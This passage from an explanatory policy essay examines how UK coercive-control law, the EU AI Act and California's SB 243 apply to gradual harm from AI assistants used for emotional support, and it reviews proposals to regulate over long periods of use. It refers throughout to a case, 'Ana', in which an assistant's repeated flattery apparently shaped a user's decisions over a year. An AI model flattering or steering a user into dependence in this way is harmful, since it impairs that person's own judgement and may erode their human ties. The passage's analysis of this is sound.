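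In England and Wales, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it an offence to "repeatedly or continuously" engage in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the person must have known, or should have known, that it would. A serious effect means that the victim either feared violence on at least two occasions or suffered serious alarm or distress that had a substantial adverse effect on their usual daily activities. Prosecutors therefore have to prove a pattern and its effect, but no single act in the pattern has to be a crime.

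Surveys, like laws about single acts, can miss repeated harm to the same person. For many years the Crime Survey for England and Wales counted no more than five incidents in any series of similar crimes against one person. Such a cap would undercount the people affected most often. In the example of 1,000 users, it would leave the scattered pattern almost unchanged at about 228 severe conversations but cut the concentrated one to 40. A survey modelled on section 76 would instead ask whether a partner repeatedly monitored, isolated or restricted someone, and how this affected their daily life.

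Researchers studying assistants could borrow this structure by looking for repeated influence in one direction together with a serious effect on the person's life. The legal test of seriousness would not suit them, because it depends on fear, alarm or distress. Ana feels none of these in December, so her year would fail the test for the same reason that it produces no regret. The offence also has a defence for people who believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and whose behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would surely use that defence for an assistant that told a stressed user to protect her time.

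### What European law says about accumulated harm

The European Union's AI Act partly recognises gradual harm. *Recital 29* refers to significant harm "including harms that may be accumulated over time", and adds that a provider need not have intended the harm. But a recital only explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it. The phrase also comes right after a passage about exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, so how far it applies to other users is debatable.

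Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the binding rule on manipulation, doesn't mention accumulated harm. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an authority must establish that a company marketed, supplied or used an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

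Ana's case would be hard to bring. Flattery isn't obviously a manipulative technique in the legal sense, although the guidelines accept that a system can learn such techniques in training without anyone intending it. An authority would also have to show that she wouldn't have sent the message anyway, which is the counterfactual problem again. The legal standard of proof is lower than the scientific one, because a "plausible causal link" and a reasonable likelihood of harm are enough. A large trial could provide evidence of that likelihood even if nobody could prove what happened to Ana.

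### Regulating trajectories instead of sessions

Some researchers want rules aimed directly at gradual change. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes between harm caused by a single bad reply, harm that builds up over a conversation, and long-term harm that shifts a person's expectations and emotional judgement without their noticing. It argues that content moderation can't prevent the long-term kind.

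In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues make specific proposals. They start from California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might be misled, and to protect vulnerable users. They want such rules to cover general-purpose assistants unambiguously, and to address how people's habits of seeking support change over time. Under their proposals:

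- Companies would tell new users that the assistant may come to provide emotional support, and that this may reduce their preference for human connection.
- The assistant would notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, and would periodically suggest sharing the same concern with a friend, relative or professional.
- Companies would stop tying emotional support to measures of engagement, such as time spent and return visits.
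- Regulators would cap how much an assistant remembers between emotionally supportive conversations.
- Major platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support goes with loneliness or less human contact.

A suggestion to talk to a friend might have stopped the harm to Ana in January, if the friend had known about the extra shifts. The notice about emotional support would have helped her less, because she already knew she had come to talk about her partner. It would better suit someone who starts with a task and drifts into confiding in the assistant.

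Several of these measures still act on single sessions. A notice looks the same whether the user is confiding in an assistant for the first time or the three-hundredth. The audits would cover longer periods, but they would find only correlations, and loneliness may itself lead people to use assistants more. The memory cap would prevent a false note about a manipulative man from shaping later advice, but it could also erase a helpful note that Ana reads too much into cancellations. The cap would not affect her habit of turning to the assistant first.

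The measures could also do harm. Repeated advice to confide in relatives may not help a user whose family is abusive. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* favours studying trajectories but warns that well-meant interventions can backfire, citing research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. It also warns against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance. To detect a trajectory, a company has to keep and analyse a history of intimate conversations, and the people most at risk have the most to lose if that history leaks. The paper recommends obtaining consent, collecting only necessary data and limiting how long it is kept.

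The main objection discussed in the paper is that studying trajectories is costly and could delay useful products. In response, the paper argues that the evidence required should depend on a product's purpose, and that companies can try reversible safeguards while better evidence is being collected. By that standard, an assistant that remembers a user's quarrels from month to month would need a long-term study, but a tool that formats spreadsheets would not.
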